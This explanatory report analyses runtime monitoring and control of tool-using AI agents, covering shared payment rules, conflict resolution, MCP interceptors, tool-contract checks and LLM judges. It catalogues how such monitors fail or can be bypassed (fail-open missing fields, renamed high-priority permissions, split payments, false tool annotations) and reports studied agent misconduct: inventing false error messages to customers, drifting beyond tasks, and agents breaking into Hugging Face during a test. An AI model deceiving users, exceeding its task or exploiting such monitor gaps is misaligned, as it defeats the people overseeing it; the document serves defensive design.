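ACS keeps no history, so for each verdict the host has to send a complete snapshot, including any earlier calls and approvals that the rule needs. The invoice agent and the refund agent could therefore load the same manifest and still get different protection if the refund agent's host leaves approvals out of its snapshots. ACS also returns only a verdict, such as allow, deny or escalate to a person, and the host has to carry it out. An agent isn't covered at all if its host never requests a verdict. In the earlier table's terms, the company shares the text of the rule, but each agent's program has to enforce it.

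The evidence is narrower than Microsoft's slogan, "Define once. Enforce everywhere." Microsoft's tests require two of its software kits, for .NET and Rust, to return identical verdicts on the same snapshots, but don't establish that two hosts will build the same snapshot from the same run. The endorsements from IBM, KPMG and others in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* include no measurements. The bank-support demonstration in the section on testing measured the effect of a rule in the ACS format, but it comes from Microsoft and concerns one agent. The specification is in beta and may still change.

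### What a shared rule has to contain

The one-sentence payment rule isn't enough for two teams to use. A version that they could share might look like this:

```
rule:       approved-payments, version 3
owner:      finance controls team
events:
  payment:  send_money   (bank server, version 2): payee, amount
            issue_refund (shop server, version 5): customer, total
  approval: result of request_approval with decision "approved"
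condition:  every payment above no_approval_limit has an unused
            approval for the same payee and amount
settings:   no_approval_limit   0 to 50,       default 0
            approval_lifetime   1 to 24 hours, default 24
if data is missing: refuse the call
```

Each tool entry includes a server and a version because a name alone is ambiguous. Two servers can both offer a tool called send_money, one that takes amounts in euros and the other in cents.

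The condition refers to payments and approvals, not to send_money. Suppose the refund agent also has a tool called issue_refund, whose arguments are "customer" and "total". The event mapping turns calls to either tool into payments with a payee and an amount, so the same condition covers both. When the company adds a tool for card payments, someone adds one line to the mapping.

Each agent's owner can adjust the rule's settings within a range set by the rule's owner. The invoice agent keeps the limit of 0, so it needs approval for every payment. The refund agent handles many small claims, so its owner raises the limit to 50. The rule's owner should be content with the loosest value in the range, because some team will choose it. An agent could stay under the limit by splitting a refund into smaller ones, so the finance team would probably want a limit on the daily total as well.

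The line about missing data prevents an easily overlooked fault. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from the same toolkit as ACS, requires a condition on a missing field to count as false without causing an error. By default, the engine allows a call that no rule matches. If the company writes "deny if approval_status is not equal to approved" and the refund agent's host omits approval_status, the condition is false, the denial doesn't apply, and the unapproved payment goes through. The company should instead allow a payment if approval_status equals "approved" and deny everything else. The same omission then blocks the refund agent's payments, so its developer will soon discover the missing field.

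The owner decides on changes and exceptions. Without an owner, people don't know whether a strange condition still has a purpose, so they are afraid to delete it. The owner should also see replay results for each agent separately, because a rule tested on one agent may behave differently on another.

### When several rules apply

A refund may fall under a company-wide rule, a finance rule and the refund team's own rule. Suppose the company-wide rule, with priority 100, denies any payment without approval, and the refund team's rule, with priority 50, allows refunds of up to 50. The two rules conflict when the refund agent proposes to refund 30 without approval. Microsoft's draft requires engines to support four ways of resolving such a conflict.

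| Method | Refund of 30 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| any denial wins | refused | one overly broad rule stops everyone |
| any permission wins | goes through | one careless rule permits everything it matches |
| highest priority wins | refused | a team can give its own rule a higher number |
| most specific rule wins | goes through | a team's rule always beats the company's |

Under "any denial wins", a call must satisfy every rule. If Aᵢ is the set of calls that rule i allows, the agent may make only the calls in

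*A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.*

Adding a rule can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so no team can weaken another team's protection by adding one. AgentCore's "forbid" rules work the same way.

The set can also shrink to nothing. If the company-wide rule demands an approval and the refund agent has no request_approval tool, every refund fails. The generic rules had the same fault on AgentDojo's recordings. Small errors add up as well. If each of n rules wrongly refuses a share b of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, the share refused by at least one of them is

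*1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.*

With ten rules that each refuse 2% of harmless calls, about 18% of harmless calls fail. "Any denial wins" is still the right choice for payments, but the company has to measure the share of harmless calls that all its rules together refuse. It should also record which rule caused each refusal, so that the rule's owner can correct it.

Microsoft's draft makes "highest priority wins" the default. To protect the organisation's denials, it discards any team rule that would replace a denial of the same name. But a team can give its permission a new name and a higher priority. The engine sorts the combined rules by priority and stops at the first match, so it would reach the team's permission before the denial. Another passage contradicts this by requiring a denial from any source to block the call. A company that uses such an engine should therefore select "any denial wins" explicitly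 and test it with a renamed, higher-priority permission.

### Recording local exceptions

Some teams need an exception. *Proposal* (Siddique, 2026) describes how Microsoft's toolkit could load rules from a hierarchy of folders, with the organisation's rules at the top. In its example, the organisation forbids agents to run shell commands, but an agent in one folder, an isolated area for experiments, can run them because that folder contains the line "inherit: false" and a rule that allows every tool call.

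That may be acceptable for experiments with no access to money, but the line removes all of the organisation's rules, including any it adds later. Siddique wants each decision to record the policies the engine applied, but that record wouldn't show which policies a folder left out.

The refund team should get a much narrower exception, with its own entry in the record:

```
exception to: approved-payments, version 3
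agent:        refund agent
allows:       refunds up to 80 without approval, only to the card that paid
reason:       damaged deliveries in the holiday season
granted by:   finance controls team
expires:      15 January
```

The finance team owns the rule, so it grants the exception. Everything else in the rule still applies to the refund agent. If the monitor records the exception next to each payment that needed it, the finance team can later count those payments and decide whether to renew the exception. When the rule moves to version 4, the exception lapses until someone confirms that it still makes sense.

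### What MCP tells a rule about a tool

Whoever writes the event mapping in a shared rule needs to know what each tool does. An MCP server can attach annotations that mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. A gateway could use these to apply the payment rule only to tools that aren't read-only, so it seems nobody would have to check each tool by hand.

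*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) points out that MCP treats tool annotations as hints, not guarantees. The server's developer writes them, and they can be wrong by mistake or on purpose. If a supplier labels settle_invoice as read-only but the tool sends money, a gateway that trusts the label will skip the payment rule. A company can safely use annotations to add checks, such as holding every call to a tool marked destructive, but it should rely on its own review of the tool before removing one.

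MCP also has no standard place for a rule. According to a session at MCP Dev Summit (2026), this has led people to build separate, custom proxies. A draft proposal, SEP-1763, would add "interceptors" to the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* describes two types. A validator inspects a message and passes or rejects it, and a mutator changes the message, for example by removing personal data. An agent's program could discover and call interceptors the same way it calls tools, and an interceptor could run inside the program, beside it or on a remote server.

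The order in which mutators and validators run matters. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from a project that builds a proxy, gives the order for outgoing messages as mutate, validate, send. If a mutator replaces "Acme" with an account number, the validator then checks the account that will receive the money. For incoming messages, validation comes first.

Under the proposal, the company could write the payment rule as a validator that any compatible gateway or agent can use. The proposal would standardise only the connection, so the company would still have to write the condition, supply the history and decide what happens when the interceptor is unavailable. The proposal has a "failOpen" setting for that last decision. MCP Hangar reports that a revised text replaced the original proposal in April 2026 and was still open on 1 May. Gupta, who consulted the original in October,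 still calls it a draft.

### A tool that changes after its rule was written

Suppose the finance team wrote the payment rule when send_money always paid in euros, and version 3 of the tool adds a currency argument. A person approves 400 euros for Acme, and the agent pays 400 pounds. The rule allows the payment because the payee and the amount match, even though the person approved euros.

ToolContractGate, Gupta's open-source prototype, is meant to catch such changes. For each tool, a person writes a contract that lists the permitted versions, the expected arguments, the permissions a caller needs, and how much the tool may change. The contract also stores a fingerprint of the tool's approved description file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The program runs ten checks of each call against the contract and returns the most severe result: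 block, hold for review, warn or allow.

In the example, a call marked version 3 fails because the contract lists only version 2. A call with the new currency argument also fails if the contract forbids unlisted arguments. Someone then has to review the new version, and can add the currency to the rule before approving the version.

Gupta tested the program on 45 invented calls, 35 of them unsafe and 10 safe. It detected all 35 unsafe calls, blocking 29, holding 3 for review and letting 3 through with a warning. It blocked or held none of the safe calls, and a check took well under a millisecond on average. Checking only the form of the arguments detected 8 of the unsafe calls.

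Gupta built the cases to match the checks, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the checks work as written. Ten invented safe calls are almost no evidence about false alarms in real use. None of the 45 cases involved a changed description file. In a separate trial, Gupta edited a description while the program was running, and the program's decisions stayed the same until he restarted it, because it computes the fingerprints only at startup.

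The fingerprint covers the gateway's own copy of the description, not the version the tool's server currently publishes. Another MCP proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a fingerprint of every tool, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). The proposal wasn't part of the protocol in May 2026.

Omissions can defeat this program too. If a request doesn't state how far it will change things, the program skips the check on the extent of the change. The program also answers a blocked call with the web status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the refusal in the body of the reply. A host that checks only the status code will make the payment anyway.

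Comparing descriptions can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. If the bank's server starts to treat all amounts as pounds, for example, every check still passes. Gupta mentions testing the tool's actual behaviour as a possible addition. The company could send a small payment between two of its own accounts every night and check that the amount received matches the amount sent.

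## What rule-based monitoring misses

Some harmful runs will comply with the payment rule even if the rule has no mistakes, every tool behaves as described, and every call passes through the monitor. As earlier sections explained, a monitor can't determine whether a missing payment will come later, can't check a requirement that compares runs, and relies on a history that someone may have falsified. Further gaps come from the meaning of messages, code that agents write, harms nobody foresaw, conflicts between rules, and predicates that are only probably true.

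### Harm in what a text says

Suppose the invoice agent tells the person who approves payments, "Acme's invoice for 400 matches our order", without having looked at the order. The person approves, and the agent pays Acme. The run satisfies the payment rule because its events are the same as in run 1. The event mapping leaves out what the agent says, so the rule cannot detect the unchecked claim.

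R-Judge contains many harms of this kind. Each record includes a user's instruction, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, a safety label and a description of the risk, according to *StepGuard* (2026). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed all 571 records with the five generic rules that had caught about 70% of the attacks on AgentDojo and STAC. The rules fired on 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%). An unsafe record was only about 1.4 times as likely as a safe one to set off a rule, compared with 2.4 times on AgentDojo.

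Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the type of harm. Most unsafe records involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of tool calls. About 29% of the attacks in STAC do harm only through text or through how the agent handles a tool's results. The rules can flag these attacks only if the agent delivers the harm with a tool that a rule covers.

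The study tested only five rules, too few to support its conclusion that R-Judge marks the limit of what rules over tool calls can reach. The rules missed one record in which an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. Kekatos and colleagues then wrote a rule against granting permanent access without earlier consent, which fired on this record and stopped firing once they added consent. It's unclear how many of the other 229 missed records more specific rules could catch.

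To detect harm in the text itself, a rule needs a language model as its predicate. A simpler safeguard for the invoice company is to use ordinary code to show the approver Acme's invoice and the original order next to the agent's message, so that the approval doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

### A task that changes along the way

An agent can also leave its task without making any unusual calls. Asked to pay Acme's invoice, it might read the payroll emails "to check the budget", then draft a report on salaries. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses 248 runs from desktop work, financial analysis and queries of patient records to test whether monitors notice such changes. In 81 runs, the agent begins normally and then drifts, for example by widening its role or pursuing a related goal. In another 87, each step seems to fit the task, but the agent leaves parts of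 it undone, relies on weak evidence or carries on after finishing. The paper calls this pseudo-consistency. The remaining 80 runs are harmless.

One of the monitors was AgentSpec with three default rules, which forbid deleting files destructively, sending data out in a web request and opening system files. The table shows averages over the three kinds of work and, for monitors that use a language model, also over three models. F1 is the same combined score as in VIGIL's tests.

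| Monitor | F1 on drift | F1 on pseudo-consistency | Harmless runs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, three default rules | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| language-model judge, one step at a time | 28.6% | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| language-model judge, three steps at a time | 32.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor, a judge that reads the whole run | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield, a model that writes and checks rules for each task | 66.0% | 67.9% | 3.4% |
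| RGE, He and colleagues' own monitor | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |

The three rules caught none of the 168 failures. This result barely tests AgentSpec, because a rule against deleting files can't detect an agent that reads too many patient records, a mismatch that He and colleagues acknowledge. The rules also covered only a Python interface, and nobody wrote task-specific rules, such as "open only the records of the patient named in the question". The result does show that a company can't rely on a small set of general-purpose rules to catch drift.

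Better rules would run into a harder problem, which is that the user's request sets the limits of the task, and the request changes with every run. The most promising reply is to derive the limits from the request automatically. In RGE, a language model first lists what the agent must achieve to complete the task. After each step, it fills in a fixed form about whether the action suits the agent's role, serves the goal and rests on evidence. Ordinary code turns the form into a deviation score uₜ and keeps a running total,

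*sₜ = γ·sₜ₋₁ + uₜ,*

where γ is the fraction of the old total that carries over. In one run, the agent has set a computer's volume to maximum by step 4 but keeps checking and adjusting. Steps 5 and 6 score 0.47 and 0.38. With γ at about 0.85, which fits the published scores, the total reaches 0.78 at step 6 and passes the alarm limit of 0.65.

RGE did well on drift, although He and colleagues created the drift cases along the same three dimensions it measures. It did much worse on pseudo-consistency outside desktop work. In one run, a financial analyst's assistant had its answer by step 5 and then added two unnecessary cross-checks, which looked like ordinary care. The total stopped at 0.64, just below the limit. RGE also averages more than 30,000 tokens per run, far more than a comparison of two payees uses.

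### Code that the agent writes

A script can hide an agent's actions behind a single tool call, as in the violation that VIGIL missed. A monitor could read the script before it runs, but no program can always determine what another program will do. Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, this limit applies to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

The argument is easy to follow for payments. Suppose a checker could read any script and always say correctly whether the script will make a payment. Take any program Q that makes no payments, and write this script:

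1. Run Q.
2. When Q finishes, pay Bolt 400.

No checker can determine for every script whether running it will make a payment. A script could run a program Q, which makes no payments itself, and then make a payment if Q finishes. A checker that worked for every script could therefore determine whether any such Q ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in general.

The theorem still allows a checker that answers "harmless", "harmful" or "unclear" and blocks every unclear script. In practice, too many scripts are unclear, for instance because they download their instructions while running. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, track confidential data through agents' shell commands. They consider it impossible to model in advance the scripts that agents write during a run. Even in a collection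 of simple command-line tasks, they had to model some commands by hand, such as xargs, which runs other commands.

A company can avoid having to predict what a script will do by writing its rules about effects. It runs the script in a sandbox, a closed environment in which every attempt to write a file or open a network connection goes to the monitor first. The event mapping turns each attempt into an event such as "connection to the bank", and the monitor refuses the connection unless it comes from send_money. The monitor then has to judge only the next effect.

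Effects contain less information than tool calls, though. A call to send_money includes a payee and an amount, while an encrypted connection reveals little more than the bank's address. The monitor can't distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry, so it has to allow both or block both. The invoice company can block both because its agent can still make payments through send_money. An agent that needs the open web for research is harder to restrict this way. Stopping any script partway may also leave its work unfinished.

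### Harms that nobody listed

A monitor can judge only the actions it sees, and only by the rules someone has written. The five generic rules missed 136 of STAC's 483 attacks, and Kekatos and colleagues count 136 attacks that end in an action outside all five rules, such as editing a spam filter, changing a calendar entry or appending text to a file. The monitor evaluated its formulas correctly in these cases. At least one miss must have had another cause, because their own example of a deletion after a call named confirm_for_deletion also raised no alarm. Agents can also reach systems that nobody meant them to touch. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

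A list of forbidden actions would let the change to the spam filter through, while a list of allowed actions would block it, just as Cedar denies by default anything not explicitly permitted. The invoice agent's allowed list needs only read_inbox, request_approval and send_money. For a programming agent, the company would have to choose between a list that interrupts useful work every day and one with an entry such as "run any command", which allows nearly everything.

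An allowed list lets run 2 through, as an access permission does, so the company still needs the payment rule. An agent that reads customer records and then emails a supplier can leak data, even if both actions are on the list. The company should use an allowed list to stop unforeseen kinds of action, and history-dependent rules to restrict dangerous uses of the allowed ones. An unforeseen misuse of an allowed tool can still get past both.

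### Rules that can't all be kept

Rules can also contribute to a fault that they don't detect. Suppose the company tells its invoice agent to pay nothing without approval, to give suppliers a helpful answer, and never to mention the approval process. Acme asks why its invoice is still unpaid. The true answer is that nobody has approved it, but the agent isn't allowed to say so. If the agent falsely writes "our bank's system is down", the payment rule doesn't flag the message, because the agent has made no payment.

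Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied this situation after a banking agent had answered a user's threat with three invented error messages. In their experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee and a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Ordinary code blocked the step the customer wanted, such as viewing a bill. Nine levels of pressure (0 to 8) gradually removed the agent's alternatives. At the lowest levels, it could still reveal data from its prompt, step out of its role or refer the customer elsewhere. At level 5, it no longer had the data and was discouraged from leaving its role. At level 6, it could not appeal to company policy, and at level 7, it was forbidden to retract earlier statements.

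| Level | Turns by the agent | Turns with an invented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 360 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 5, four long sessions | 240 | 14 |
| 7, four long sessions | 240 | 71 |

Each of the eight long sessions had 60 turns. Six contained at least one invented explanation, with the first appearing between turn 11 and turn 32. In one, the agent told the customer that a hand-off between the customer record system and the billing module was taking longer than expected. The agent's prompt mentioned only a customer screen with a loading symbol, not a billing module.

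In six further trials, Rodríguez and colleagues gave the agent the correct billing data partway through. The agent used the data when it hadn't yet made anything up, but ignored it in all four trials where it had already made things up in two or more turns. The researchers call this a "point of no return" but warn that they ran only one trial per condition.

The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4o can behave this way, but they don't show how often deployed agents do. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The invention was also less spontaneous than they suggest. Each level adds to the previous instructions, which permit "plausible explanations" from level 2, hint at excuses from level 3, and include examples and fragments of error messages at level 7. Permission and hints alone weren't enough, however, since the agent invented nothing in the 360 turns at levels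 0 to 3. The count also depends on how an invention is defined. At level 4, the agent cited audit restrictions that weren't in its prompt, but the table lists no inventions at that level.

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest checking before each answer whether the agent can satisfy all its rules, and handing over to a person if it can't. They haven't tested this. A constraint solver could do the check for rules about tool calls, but not for an instruction such as "be helpful". It's simpler to exempt one honest answer from every rule, such as "I can't help with this, so I've passed it to a colleague". One result supports this exemption: at level 5, the agent invented explanations in four of five bank roles. The exception was the compliance officer, for whom "I am not authorised to comment" was a natural answer.

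The company could also add a rule that the agent may report a technical error only if an earlier tool result contains that error. The rule would still need a predicate that recognises such reports in the agent's messages, and that predicate would sometimes be wrong.

### Predicates that are only probably true

Suppose the company forbids its agents to send confidential data to suppliers, and a classifier decides which texts are confidential. The classifier gives one email a probability of 0.45 and another 0.25. If the monitor treats anything below 0.5 as harmless, it lets an agent combine both emails and send the result to Acme. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70. The monitor misses this risk because it turns each probability into a yes or no instead of combining them.

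Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and calculate the highest risk that is consistent with them. In their main example, an agent removes confidential details from file A with a redaction tool, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. The monitor has three estimates:

- A contains confidential data with probability 0.9.
- B contains confidential data with probability 0.2.
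- The redaction fails with probability 0.1.

The combined file is confidential if A is confidential and the redaction fails, or if B is confidential. The probability of two things happening together can't exceed the smaller of their probabilities, so the first case has a probability of at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. The probability that at least one of two things happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the total risk is at most

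*0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.*

If the three facts were independent, the first case would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total would be

*0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.*

A monitor that blocks at a risk of 0.3 would stop the file under the first calculation and send it under the second. Assuming independence here can dangerously understate the risk. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, the assumption gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that overlooks an unusual name the first time will probably overlook it again, so the risk may still be 0.1.

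The exact calculation considers every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case. If the initial estimates are right, the monitor therefore never underestimates the risk, though it may block too much.

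The tests covered 197 command-line runs and 377 runs from ATBench, a collection of agent trajectories, but left out the most complicated ones. At risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, as the proof predicts. At least 98% of the runs it blocked were above the limit. A check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. A monitor that first turned each probability into a yes or no missed 4% to 30% of the runs it should have blocked.

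These figures show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but not how many leaks the method would prevent, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier's probabilities and the redaction failures at random. In real use, if the classifier gives a confidential file a 0.02 probability of being confidential because it doesn't recognise a project's code name, the calculated risk will be too low. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect the error rates, but an attacker could try to word a text so that the classifier misses it.

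Worst-case bounds also become useless in long runs. If an agent combines ten files, each with a 0.1 probability of error, the upper bound on the probability of at least one error is 1, whereas it would be 0.65 if the errors were independent. A monitor using the upper bound would block almost everything or keep asking a person. Data on which errors tend to occur together can lower the bound, but someone has to collect it.

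### Judges and learned detectors

Language-model judges and trained classifiers can catch harms that nobody has written a rule for. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared hand-written rules with a general-purpose language model on realistic cases unlike those the rules were designed for. The rules judged 48% of the cases correctly. The model judged about 84% to 85% correctly and blocked almost no harmless actions.

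Judges don't always do this well. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to recognise runs in which a malicious tool had misled the agent, without any training for the task. It rejected about 76% of the malicious runs but more than 80% of the harmless ones, so a rejection was, if anything, slight evidence that a run was harmless. Small models trained on such runs had error rates between about 5% and 19%. The judges in He and colleagues' comparison flagged almost no harmless runs but missed most of the drift, even when one of them read the whole run. A company therefore has to measure both error rates on its own runs, especially because when harm is rare, most alarms will be false even if the judge flags only a small share of harmless runs.

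A judge can also recognise that a run is unsafe but misdiagnose the problem, as all four evaluators did in two cases from *ATBench* (2026). A reviewer who relied on the diagnosis might correct the wrong thing. A helpful-looking final answer can mislead a judge too because, as *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) points out, it may accompany an unsafe tool call. Some detectors classify runs without asking a model for a verdict. The one in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a language model's internal states, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, so it needs a model whose internals are accessible.

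The invoice company could use a judge alongside the payment rule. The judge would check the agent's message to the approver against Acme's invoice and order, and hold the payment if they don't match. It shouldn't be able to release a payment that the rule has refused, because an email from Bolt that misleads the agent may also mislead a judge that reads it.
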